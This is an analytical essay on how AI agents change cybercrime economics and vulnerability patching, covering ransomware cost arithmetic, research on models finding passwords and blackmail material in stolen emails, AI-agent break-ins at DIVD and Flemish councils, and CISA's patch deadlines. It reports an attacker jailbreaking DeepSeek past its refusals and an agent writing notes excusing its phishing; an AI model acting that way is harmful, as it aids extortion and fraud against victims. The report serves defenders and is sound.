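How small a target can be and still be worth attacking depends on the cost of collecting the money as well as the cost of getting in. Write B for the cost of a successful break-in and H for the cost of trying to get money out of one victim. Let q be the fraction of victims who pay, and c the share of each payment that goes to whoever launders it. The attacker breaks even when each paying victim hands over

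R = (B + H) / (q × (1 − c)).

For B, the Cairn campaign provides a figure of about $50 in AI use per success. The other figures here are invented. Suppose one victim in ten pays, laundering costs a fifth of the money, and an accomplice spends $150 worth of time and rented servers on each victim, whether or not the victim pays. For comparison, suppose a human specialist costs $1,000 a day, spends a day on each attempt and, like the Cairn agents, succeeds once in 12 tries.

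| How the attacker works | Cost of break-in | Cost of pursuing payment | Payment needed from each victim who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist breaks in and an accomplice collects | $12,000 | $150 | about $152,000 |
| An AI agent breaks in and an accomplice collects | $50 | $150 | $2,500 |
| An AI agent breaks in and also does most of the collecting | $50 | $10 | $750 |

The specialist can make a living only from victims who will pay six-figure sums. At $2,500, the dentist becomes worth attacking, and so does a law office or a small manufacturer that can't work without its files. A family that would pay $500 to get its photographs back isn't worth attacking even in the last row. A football club with a good backup and nothing to hide is never worth attacking for money, because it won't pay.

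Costs far below fifty dollars are on record. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports what the security company SOCRadar found on a French-speaking criminal's server. His AI agent had attacked 19,979 installations of Metabase, a program for exploring databases, and taken full control of 1,093 of them without using any zero-days. By his own accounts, the AI use cost him about $27, or two and a half cents per installation taken over. All the installations ran the same program, so the agent could presumably work out a method once and repeat it, whereas the Cairn agents had to explore each website afresh.

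But in the second row of the table, cutting the cost of the break-in from $50 to nothing lowers the required payment only from $2,500 to $1,875, because collecting still costs $150.

The answer depends much more on the fraction of victims who pay. If only one in 100 pays, the $2,500 becomes $25,000, and many small firms are again not worth attacking. Good backups and banks that hold up suspicious transfers protect people by lowering this fraction. They also protect people who have neither, since an attacker who can't tell the two groups apart has to bear the cost of attacking both. But AI may raise the fraction who pay, by finding something that even a person with perfect backups would pay to keep private.

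### What a model can find in a victim's files

Many ransomware gangs now threaten to publish the data they steal as well as encrypting it, but often nobody has sorted through the gigabytes they took. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could find the material a victim would pay most to keep private. They tested mainly on a public collection of half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

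They first searched the emails for passwords. A standard tool, of the kind companies use to stop confidential data leaking out, found slightly more than 300 with a precision just under 70%, meaning that about three in ten of its results weren't passwords. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%. The standard tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, and the model cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is more profitable for a thief if a password is worth more than 40 cents to him. People put passwords in emails more often in 2002 than they do now, so a modern mailbox would probably yield fewer, but there is no obvious reason why the model would stop outperforming the standard tool.

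Finding blackmail material is harder, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of innocent-looking messages. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's emails at a time and told it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly identified one man's wife, with whom he discussed groceries, and the colleague he was having an affair with. It was the only model they found that could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection of emails would cost several thousand dollars.

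If the total was $3,000, each person's emails cost $20 to read. That is cheap for a criminal who has already broken into a rich person's account. But Carlini and colleagues describe only one such secret from the emails, the affair, so a criminal reading everyone's mail might have spent thousands of dollars for each person he could blackmail. In 2025 the researchers judged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

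Businesses have secrets too, and those were cheaper to find. Carlini and colleagues ran a model on 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings for at most $15. The recordings total about 23 hours, so a person would have needed three working days just to listen to them. The model found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which staff arranged to invent a reason for an outage.

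Paper records are no safer once they have been scanned. In 83,741 scanned pages of US government files on the Kennedy assassination, some of them handwritten, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, while standard tools found 142. Clinics and councils hold many similar records. Photos can expose private individuals too. One of the researchers supplied 540 from their own phone, and the models used them to work out relatives' names, birth dates and addresses, along with medical information from a scanned invoice.

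The method did badly on material that didn't come from a victim. The researchers searched a million random images from the web, at about a cent each, and ended up with 12 that contained real financial information, a cost of more than $800 per useful image. The method seems to pay only for someone who already has private files to search, which a successful break-in provides.

These prices are from early 2025 and have almost certainly fallen. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. If the price of the ability needed for the blackmail test has since fallen by the same factor, reading all 150 people's emails would now cost some tens of dollars, well under a dollar per person. This is an extrapolation, but the $27 Metabase campaign suggests it is not far-fetched. At that price,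 a criminal could have a model read everything he steals. If doing so raised the share of victims who pay from one in ten to one in five, the $2,500 in the table would fall to about $1,250.

The models' mistakes would protect few people. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack that fails 10% of the time because of hallucinations is worth only 10% less to the attacker. But blackmail has weaknesses that predate these models. Victims can't be sure the criminal will delete anything, and some will go to the police or confess to their wives.

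### The break-in at DIVD

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group, scans the internet for systems with known flaws and warns their owners for free. Its incident-response team, DIVD CSIRT, reports that DIVD sent warnings about 90,304 vulnerable internet addresses in 2025. Few organisations of its size can match its expertise, but it had very little money. Its 2025 accounts show lower income than expected and cuts in staff costs, and from January 2026 it paid nobody on its management team.

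YAC News gives the times of the break-in from a forensic report by Merlon Security, which investigated it. On Monday 21 September 2026 an attacker began probing DIVD's systems, and at 19:27 UTC he got in through Zammad, the software that ran its helpdesk. DIVD's monitoring raised an alert at 19:43. In the Netherlands it was a quarter to ten in the evening. A volunteer first looked at the alert at 03:04 UTC, seven hours and 21 minutes later, and DIVD contained the attacker at 23:24 UTC on 22 September. He had then been inside for almost 28 hours. (YAC News says about 26, which doesn't fit its own times.)

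The two previously unknown flaws in Zammad let the attacker take over other users' logged-in sessions, run code and gain full control of the server. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes DIVD as saying this took seconds because an AI agent was doing it. From there the attacker reached other services and copied data, including volunteers' DIVD email addresses and possibly their contact details, which criminals could use to impersonate them.

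There is good evidence that the intruder used an AI agent. He created an account called artex.ops and left files numbered the way ARTEX numbers its jobs. His scripts also contained the agent's notes justifying its actions as acceptable and not really phishing. DIVD remarked that a human attacker wouldn't bother to write such notes.

Lahousse reports that in other attacks, security researchers at Unit 42 measured a median of 23.9 seconds between commands when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. At those speeds, a person could have run about 1,100 commands, and an agent almost 19,000, in the roughly seven hours before anyone looked at DIVD's alert. Small organisations have always left alerts unread overnight, but this used to matter less because an intruder working by hand might not have got very far by morning.

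But the alert went unread for only about a quarter of the 28 hours. Another 20 passed between the volunteer's first look and containment, so someone on night duty wouldn't necessarily have ended the attack quickly. They also couldn't have saved the helpdesk server, which the attacker controlled before the alert went off. DIVD says the damage was limited by its response team's work and by the division of its network into separate parts, which kept the attacker from going deeper. Except for the Zammad flaws, the attack fits an observation by the Dutch company Eye Security, quoted by Lahousse, that AI agents get around weak or missing protections but don't break the ones that are properly in place.

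DIVD is also not a typical small organisation. It knows about vulnerabilities that vendors haven't fixed, information that both spies and criminals would want. Nobody has established why the attacker chose it. The case is therefore weak evidence that skilled attacks now reach targets of no particular value, though it is much better evidence of what happens when such an attack reaches competent people who have day jobs and don't keep watch overnight.

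### Councils, schools and clinics

Criminals used ransomware to extort small organisations long before they had AI agents, and Carlini and colleagues note that ready-made tools for this extortion are available. In July 2021, one gang exploited flaws in Kaseya software that IT contractors use to manage their customers' computers, and encrypted the files of as many as 1,500 businesses, many of them small. A break-in at a small clinic in 2026 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a change.

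The clearest recent case that did involve AI affected 82 councils serving about 1.2 million residents in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. According to Lahousse, an attacker stole data on residents and staff, including names, addresses, national identity numbers and bank account numbers, from a company that provided services to the councils. He used an AI agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and got past the model's refusals with a jailbreak, wording that makes a model ignore its safeguards. Some of the data have already circulated, and data from at least one council are for sale.

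The attack needed no great skill. The supplier had left its administration page open to the internet behind a weak password, had not encrypted the files and had not kept each council's data separate. A human attacker who thought to look there could have got in just as well. There is no sign that the attacker entered any council's own network, so a council that had spent heavily on its own defences would still have lost its residents' data.

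Shared suppliers are a problem for proportional protection whether or not AI is involved. Each council bases its level of protection on the value of its own data, and the average council in this group has fewer than 15,000 residents. But one break-in at the supplier gives an attacker the data of all 82. In October 2026 an intruder got into eSignFlow, a service that more than 120 Belgian local authorities use to sign documents, again through an administration page that outsiders could reach. *Inbraak bij eSignFlow en miljarden weg bij Binance* (Lahousse, 2026) gives no sign that AI was involved, and reports that the intruder had access for more than 31 hours and that the company noticed him only after almost 30.

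Schools have the same problem with suppliers, and the value of their data is also hard to estimate. IBTimes UK's *Nevada Demands Answers From Navigate360 After Hack* (2026) covers a breach at the company behind SafeVoice, a service for confidential tips about safety in Nevada's schools. The breach affected several states and exposed millions of records. A school that loses such records faces some embarrassment and expense. A pupil who reported a violent classmate in confidence could suffer far more, but the school's calculation doesn't include her loss. Card thieves would have had little use for these tips, but a model that can find an affair in someone's emails could search them for families to blackmail.

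Medical practices have also been victims, including doctors' clinics in Luxembourg in September 2026 (Cimpanu, 2026, *Ukraine's top prosecutor resigns amid scam call center scandal*). But a list of victims can't show how much of the risk to small organisations is new. That would require knowing whether small organisations make up a larger share of victims than they did before AI agents appeared, and whether the additional victims would have been too poor to interest a ransomware gang. The Metabase campaign is the closest evidence, because an attacker who takes over 1,093 installations for $27 has hardly any reason to consider how rich their owners are.

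### Small languages

Small languages also protected their speakers at no cost. A fraudster impersonating the Icelandic tax office had to write good Icelandic, which few criminals can do. Others could hire someone fluent, but that costs about as much for a language with 300,000 speakers as for one with 300 million, and the smaller language offers far fewer potential victims.

Suppose a scam takes $1,000 from one in every 30,000 people it reaches. It would bring in $10 million in a country of 300 million people, but only $10,000 in a country of 300,000, which doesn't cover an accomplice who wants $15,000 to do the writing. If a language model does the writing for a few dollars, the small country becomes profitable too. The same arithmetic applies to attacks on software with few users.

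Machine translation had already weakened this protection, but stilted wording still gave many frauds away, and a long fraud needs convincing replies as well as a convincing first email. A model that can keep up thousands of conversations in the victims' own language removes much of the reason for using an implausible story, such as the Nigerian prince, to put off sceptics. Its messages also lack the bad grammar that was the best clue for people who had learned to look for it.

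The language a file was written in could also protect its passwords after a theft. Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 Enron documents, half of which contained passwords, and translated them into several languages. Standard tools found about as many passwords in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. They found roughly 100 fewer in Japanese and only 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of the English figure. The number found by a language model varied by no more than 6% between languages.

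Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin each have hundreds of millions of speakers, so documents in those languages were protected because nobody had adapted the tools to them. Truly small languages are harder for models, which have had much less text to learn from and may still write clumsy Faroese. But that hardly matters to an attacker who only needs to understand what they have stolen.

There is less evidence from actual fraud. Lahousse describes a campaign in early November 2026 that delivered 7,647 emails in the name of MyMinfin, the Belgian tax portal, demanding an invented fine of €52. Belgian criminals could have written the email without help, so its local detail is weak evidence that attackers no longer need local knowledge. Break-ins show more clearly that language no longer confines attackers, since the Chinese-speaking Cairn group mostly attacked targets abroad.

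A foreign fraudster still has to get the money out. In a small country, he may need an account at one of a few local banks and someone with local identity papers to open it, and a language model can't supply either. Those banks can also warn one another, and most of their customers, within a day. This protects victims much less if they pay in cryptocurrency or by card to a foreign website, because their money doesn't have to pass through a local accomplice.

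## Fixing only the flaws that attackers are expected to use

Installing updates is one of the cheapest defences a small organisation has, and it would have blocked some of the attacks described above. For example, the GitLab server that ARTEX took over for about €2 was only two months out of date. Yet hardly any organisation installs every update promptly. A patch can break a program that relied on the old behaviour, so careful staff test it first. Some systems can't be restarted whenever a patch arrives, such as a hospital's patient records system in the middle of the day. Staff also have to find where the faulty software is running, which is difficult when it is built into other products.

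Most organisations are therefore always behind on patching. In Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that a US government list identifies as already used in attacks, down from 38% a year earlier.

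Defenders can't fix every flaw, so they try to fix the ones attackers will use and leave the rest for later. This worked because attackers used so few. Michael Roytman of Empirical Security said in an interview reposted on longform.social that roughly 48,000 flaws were published in 2025 and about 700 had evidence of exploitation. Anyone who knew in advance which 700 could have postponed more than 98% of the fixes. Attackers used few flaws largely because few people could build exploits, and those who could needed only a handful to make a living.

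### CVSS, EPSS and the known-exploited list

Each published flaw gets a number in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and security staff call each entry a CVE. Organisations use three main tools to decide which CVEs to deal with first.

The oldest is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, an analyst chooses from a few fixed options for each property of the flaw, and each option has a number attached. For a flaw whose effects stay within the faulty component, the score is

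score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw has an exploitability of 3.9 if an attacker can use it over the internet (0.85), under no special conditions (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without the victim doing anything (0.85). If it also gives the attacker complete control, each of the three losses counts as 0.56 and the impact is 5.9. The score is then 9.8, or "critical".

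The complexity term accounts for an attacker's effort. Analysts rate complexity as high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, so that he has to prepare for each target. The term then falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score from 9.8 to 8.1, which lowers the rating from "critical" to "high". The reduction is the same whether a person does the preparing or an AI agent does it for a few cents. The formula has no term for the number of attackers. An optional adjustment lowers the score when nobody has an exploit yet, but most published scores leave it out. Version 4, from 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on experts' rankings, though analysts still rate complexity.

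CVSS measures how bad an attack would be and was never meant to predict whether one will happen. FIRST publishes a second score for that, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It is a daily estimate, for every CVE, of

P(someone records an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | what is known about it today).

The estimate comes from a statistical model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its developers train it on past flaws and on records of attack attempts from security companies' sensors. The inputs, of which the 2023 version used more than 1,400, include the software's maker, the type of flaw, its age, its CVSS ratings and whether exploit code is public. None of them measures how many attackers there are or how skilled they are. The model reflects both indirectly, because the attack records it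 was trained on show what attackers at the time were able and willing to do.

The third tool is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since 2021. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* explains that CISA introduced the list together with an order to federal agencies to fix the listed flaws within set times. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and defenders can do something about it. Many organisations delay fixing a flaw because it isn't on the list, although the list doesn't predict which flaws attackers will use. Companies such as VulnCheck, which tracks flaws and exploits, keep longer lists of their own.

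### A model trained on yesterday's attackers

Suppose attackers have exploited 10% of past flaws that had public exploit code and 0.5% of the others. If 1,000 of 10,000 new flaws have public code, then at the same rates attackers will exploit 100 of those and 45 of the remaining 9,000. A company that immediately fixes only the 1,000 with public code avoids more than two thirds of the danger with a tenth of the work.

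Public code was a useful sign that a flaw would be attacked because most attackers couldn't write their own. Suppose AI lets them, and the rate for flaws without public code rises to 1.5%. Attackers will then use 135 of those flaws, more than the 100 that the company fixed. A model fitted to the old records will still give each flaw without public code a probability of 0.5%, so its error will be largest for the flaws it rates least likely to be used. (These rates are invented.)

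Retraining eventually corrects this kind of error, since the new attacks become training data. But retraining can use only recorded attacks, and it takes many of them to change the model's predictions.

AI is also making published exploits a less reliable sign of risk. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's staff check the sample exploits, or proofs of concept, that people post on GitHub. They used to accept about 51% as real and in 2026 have accepted about 45%. Most of the rejected postings contain no exploit, often just an AI-written summary, and the next largest group is AI-written code that doesn't work. Peterson writes that many commercial products treat these postings as signs of risk without checking them. Such a product will give a high score to a flaw that has only fake code and a low score to one for which a criminal's AI has privately written a working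 exploit.

Even before 2026, estimates of how many flaws had exploit code differed widely. VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 of the flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and thought much of the growth in exploits came from AI-written code, some of it useless. Roytman's figure for flaws published in 2025 was under 3,000.

### A steady share of a doubled total

Forecasts of the number of new flaws in 2026 were too low. In the middle of the year FIRST expected about 66,000, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that by September experts expected 96,000. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, which Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions other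 causes, such as organisations clearing backlogs of flaws that had not yet been given a CVE number.

The exploited share, the fraction of published flaws known to have been used in attacks, fell by about a quarter from 2025 to 2026. VulnCheck calculates it by dividing the number of flaws first seen in attacks during a period by the number published in that period. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 exploited flaws for 2025, which works out at 1.8%. For 2026 up to mid-November, the count is 1,363 out of 100,222, or about 1.4%. People who think the alarm about AI is exaggerated often cite this fall.

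The number of flaws used in attacks matters more to defenders than their share of all flaws. If that share stays constant while the total doubles, the number used in attacks doubles too. The number of flaws newly used in attacks rose by 54%, from 884 to 1,363, with seven weeks of the year still to go.

This seems to have happened within 2026. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. That was also 1.4% of the flaws published, which implies a total of about 35,000. That leaves roughly 65,000 published and 868 newly exploited between 1 July and mid-November. The share hardly changed, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose from fewer than three a day to more than six. VulnCheck made the two counts months apart and may have added late evidence in between, so the exact rates are uncertain.

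CISA's shorter list also shows an increase, but a smaller one. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions up to 27 November, 45% more than the 224 in the same part of 2025. The two years were close until the end of July, at 172 and 152 additions. From August on, CISA added 152 flaws, against 72 a year earlier. In October, Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reported Cisco Talos figures that fit this well, with published flaws up 105% on the year before and additions to CISA's list up 37%. Talos's increase in additions is smaller than KBY's because Talos was writing before a busy November.

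Google's numbers are much lower. Greig reports that 141 flaws were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count is higher because it also includes old flaws that attackers used for the first time this year, and many in products that Google's investigators rarely see. The trend is similar, though. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's monthly average rose from 10.5 exploited flaws to 18, of which zero-days rose from eight to 11. The rest, which attackers first used after a fix existed, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven, so most of the growth came from attacks that a prompt update could have stopped.

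Microsoft's October release fixed 1,415 flaws by Talos's count, up from about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already used one of them, compared with three of the 975 in September's release. It is good news that so few were known to have been used before Microsoft fixed them, but a count made on the day of release covers only attacks that came before the fix. It doesn't measure how many of the flaws attackers will use against customers who update late.

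The 1.4% also isn't the chance that attackers will use a particular new flaw. Only 47.7% of the flaws VulnCheck added in 2025 had a 2025 CVE number, and the rest were older. That 47.7% is about 420 flaws, or less than 0.9% of those published that year. Attackers will likewise start using some of this year's flaws in 2027 or later, and nobody can say yet how many.

Garrity thinks the danger from AI has been real but modest. He identified 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI's help and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. This is good evidence that a flaw is no more dangerous because an AI found it. The rate doesn't measure what attackers do with AI, because they could use it to build an exploit for any published flaw, whoever found it. His data also stop at the end of June, and both VulnCheck's list and CISA's have grown faster since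 then.

### Attacks that nobody records

All these counts have the same bias. They include an attack only if somebody was watching, recognised which flaw the attacker used and reported it. Sensors usually recognise an attack by matching it to a pattern written for that particular flaw, and security companies write patterns for products that many of their customers have.

WordPress, the most common software for running websites, shows how much the count of exploited flaws depends on who is looking for them. Garrity found that the count rose steeply for flaws published from 2024 on, which was when three WordPress security companies began assigning CVE numbers to flaws in its add-ons on a large scale. Website software now makes up a third of VulnCheck's list. One of the three companies, Patchstack, was the first to report attacks on 70 of the 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, while CISA was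 first for 19. Criminals had probably been attacking WordPress add-ons for years before 2024, and the attacks appeared in the statistics once a company had a reason to count them.

VulnCheck also runs decoys, real computers with known flaws that it leaves open to attack. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against these decoys. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list, so a company that waited for CISA to list a flaw before fixing it would have ignored the other 49.

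The bias would matter less if it stayed constant, because the official count would still show the trend correctly. But AI may increase attacks most where investigators notice the fewest. If attackers used 100 flaws in popular products, where investigators notice 80% of them, and 100 in obscure products, where they notice 10%, the official count would be 90. If AI then made exploits easier to develop and the number of flaws used in obscure products doubled, the true total would rise by half, from 200 to 300, but the official count would rise only from 90 to 100.

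CISA's list gives no real sign that attackers are moving to less popular products. KBY Technologies believes the shift is already visible, because CISA's additions in 2026 involved 123 makers of software and equipment, up from 92 in 2025. But a longer list will naturally include more makers, and the number of flaws per maker rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.6. If CISA seldom hears about attacks on less popular products, its list may not be able to show such a shift.

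The lists can also include flaws that have caused no losses, because CISA and VulnCheck both accept failed attempts as evidence of exploitation. KBY found 28 new entries marked as used by ransomware gangs, compared with 29 a year earlier, although it can take time to learn that a gang has used a flaw.

### From a published fix to an attack

A patch protects those who install it and tells everyone else where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one, and the lines that changed usually include the mistake. With open-source software the change is there to read. With closed products it takes a specialist to work it out from the compiled program, and turning the discovery into a reliable exploit takes more work. Defenders used to have that time to install the update. (What happens to a flaw before a fix exists is a separate problem, which concerns secrecy.)

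Language models are good at reading code and explaining the difference between two versions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the source of the Google figures above, explains in a passage quoted by Greig that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches, announcements and sample exploits than to look for new zero-days. Early in 2026, an AI research agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of the flaw's publication, and another five within seven days. The agent was working for the defenders, and the account doesn't prove that the attackers used AI, but with six groups exploiting the flaw within a week, a company that tests updates before installing them had very little time.

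By November 2026, Google had evidence of the whole process running without people. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one AI framework exploited patched flaws with no human input, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) confirms that the victims were real. The practice of waiting depended on the skilled labour needed to turn a patch into an exploit. One framework is a small sample, but it shows that this labour is no longer always necessary.

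Published figures for the time to exploit range from a day to almost three months. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 in 2026. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw being published and appearing on CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5. VulnCheck's median, from publication to the first evidence of an attack, fell from 120 days to 80. The security company CrowdStrike, which Cornelißen cites, found that 88% of attacks using a public proof of concept began within 48 hours of its release.

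These figures measure different things. VulnCheck includes flaws that nobody exploited until years after publication, which raises the median. An average of 24 hours can't include many such flaws, so Leslie's figure presumably covers only those that attackers exploited quickly. CrowdStrike measures from when exploit code appears, which may be weeks after the patch.

They all point to faster attacks, but Garrity's more detailed data are mixed. The proportion of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Attackers used around 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, although many more flaws were published. So the fall in the median must come from flaws that attackers first used more than a month after publication. Part of the fall may be due to the larger supply of recent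 flaws, which lowers the typical age of an exploited flaw even if attackers work no faster. The case for a collapse in the time to exploit was therefore weaker in June than the headlines suggested. It rests more on later events and on individual examples such as BeyondTrust.

Defenders patched too slowly even before attackers sped up. Attackers were using about 116 of the 495 flaws in Garrity's count by the day the flaws were published, too early for any patching schedule to help. They began using roughly 85 more within a month. The median patching time was 43 days, so more than half of the updates were still missing when those attacks came.

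### Deadlines of three days

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its rules for federal agencies with a directive, BOD 26-04. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The old rules mostly gave agencies 14 to 21 days to fix a flaw on the known-exploited list, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). The new deadline depends on the answers to four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out in full.

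| Reachable from the internet | Attack can be automated | Control the attacker gains | Deadline if on CISA's list | Deadline if not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 60 days |
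| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The first row breaks with the practice of waiting for attacks. If a flaw gives total control of a system on the internet and an attack can be automated, agencies have three calendar days to fix it, even if nobody has seen it exploited. They must also check for a break-in, because three days will be too late for some flaws.

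How much the directive relies on attackers' limits depends on the second column, which records whether an attack is automatable. CERT/CC counts an attack as automatable if attackers can reliably automate its first four stages, from finding targets to breaking in. For many flaws the answer used to be no, because someone had to study each target and adapt the exploit. An AI agent can do some of that work. For a flaw that isn't on CISA's list, changing the answer from no to yes always shortens the deadline. On an internet-facing system, the deadline drops from 14 days to three if the flaw gives total control, and from 60 to 14 if it gives partial control. The deadlines can therefore shorten as attackers improve, provided that someone keeps revising the answers, since one from 2024 may already be wrong even if the flaw hasn't changed.

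Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to apply the directive in full. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, has set the same date for its matching rules. CISA can't impose the deadlines on anyone else, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that CISA has urged other organisations to adopt similar ones. CISA has already set very short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported one such order in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is a programming language behind many websites.

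Three days is still longer than the 24-hour average Leslie gives, and 14 days would have been too long for the BeyondTrust flaw. Shorter deadlines also leave less time for testing. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A hospital that installs every update on the first day will probably cause itself an outage eventually, and has to weigh that against the chance of being attacked while it tests updates.

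Private companies often make promises about patching that they will find harder to keep. Hinton points out that insurers commonly ask applicants how quickly they patch critical flaws. Microsoft's October release alone covered 85 of them.

### Whether a longer list makes sorting more important

Many security specialists draw the opposite conclusion from the increase in new flaws. They argue that if the list has doubled and most of it is harmless, picking out the few flaws that attackers use matters more than ever. Roytman, who helped to develop EPSS, says that the risk to a company is "not directly related" to the number of flaws published. Talos similarly says in Hinton's article that attackers need only enough working exploits to reach their targets, and that they use the same ones repeatedly.

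Fixing only the flaws that attackers are expected to use saves a great deal of work. FIRST compared two rules using the attacks recorded in October 2023. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more meant fixing 57% of all flaws, and it covered 82% of those that attackers used. Fixing every flaw to which EPSS gave a probability of at least 10% meant fixing 2.7% of all flaws, and it covered 63% of those used. If the same proportions held, the CVSS rule would have required about 28,000 fixes for the flaws of 2025 and 58,000 for those of 2026 so far, while the EPSS rule would have required about 1,300 and 2,700. (The real increase under CVSS may be smaller, because Trend Micro reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved.) No organisation has all of this software, but the ratio is similar for one that has a hundredth of it. A team that can't grow and doesn't prioritise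 will spend nearly all its time on flaws that nobody attacks.

In the same test, the EPSS rule missed 37% of the flaws that attackers used. The same share of VulnCheck's totals would be about 325 flaws in 2025 and 500 in 2026, not counting attacks that nobody recorded. The combined risk also grows with the number of flaws postponed. If a company postpones fixing 1,000 flaws, each with an independent 0.1% chance of exploitation in the next month, there is a 63% chance that attackers somewhere will use at least one of them. With 2,000 such flaws, the chance is 86%.

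Talos's argument about reuse is also weaker than it looks. Attackers reuse a few exploits because each new one has been expensive. If an agent can build an exploit for whatever outdated program it finds on a victim's network, it doesn't need to stick to the flaws other criminals use. Nobody has shown that this is common yet, and as long as old exploits keep working, attackers have little reason to pay even a few dollars for new ones. But an unusual exploit would be worth trying against a defender who has fixed the popular flaws.

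It makes sense for defenders to fix the most urgent flaws first, but not to assume a flaw is safe because nobody has been seen using it. The two are easy to confuse because defenders use EPSS and the known-exploited list for both. Evidence of attacks is an excellent reason to fix a flaw today. Lack of evidence was a fair reason to leave one for two months when few people could build an exploit, but it is now a poor reason if the system is on the internet. Whether outsiders can reach the system and how much control the flaw would give them are a better basis for deciding what can wait, because these facts about the defender's own network don't become outdated when attackers improve.

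The last two rows of CISA's directive depend most on attackers' limits. They let a flaw that gives total control wait for the next major upgrade, perhaps for years. The reasoning is that outsiders can't reach the system and that exploiting the flaw would take manual work. At DIVD, the intruder took over the internet-facing helpdesk server and then used it to reach other services. An agent inside a network may be able to reach flaws that outsiders can't, and it can keep trying them all night.

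## Relying on obscure protocols and closed designs

Owners often leave a system unpatched because outsiders can't reach it and few would understand it if they could. Cryptographers learned long ago not to rely on keeping a design secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even after the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works. Under this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, security depends only on the key, a short secret that users can change whenever they like.

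An army that loses a key can choose another the same day, but if the enemy learns a secret design, the army has to invent and build a new system and retrain everyone who uses it. A good key is also much harder to discover than a design. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing how a sound cipher works doesn't help an attacker narrow them down. A product's design is inside every copy, so anyone who buys one can take it apart to study the design.

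Many makers of industrial controllers, radios and other specialised equipment relied on keeping their designs secret, or assumed that no attacker would bother to study them. Security specialists call this security through obscurity, usually as an insult, but it protected many of its users for decades.

### When hiding a design helps

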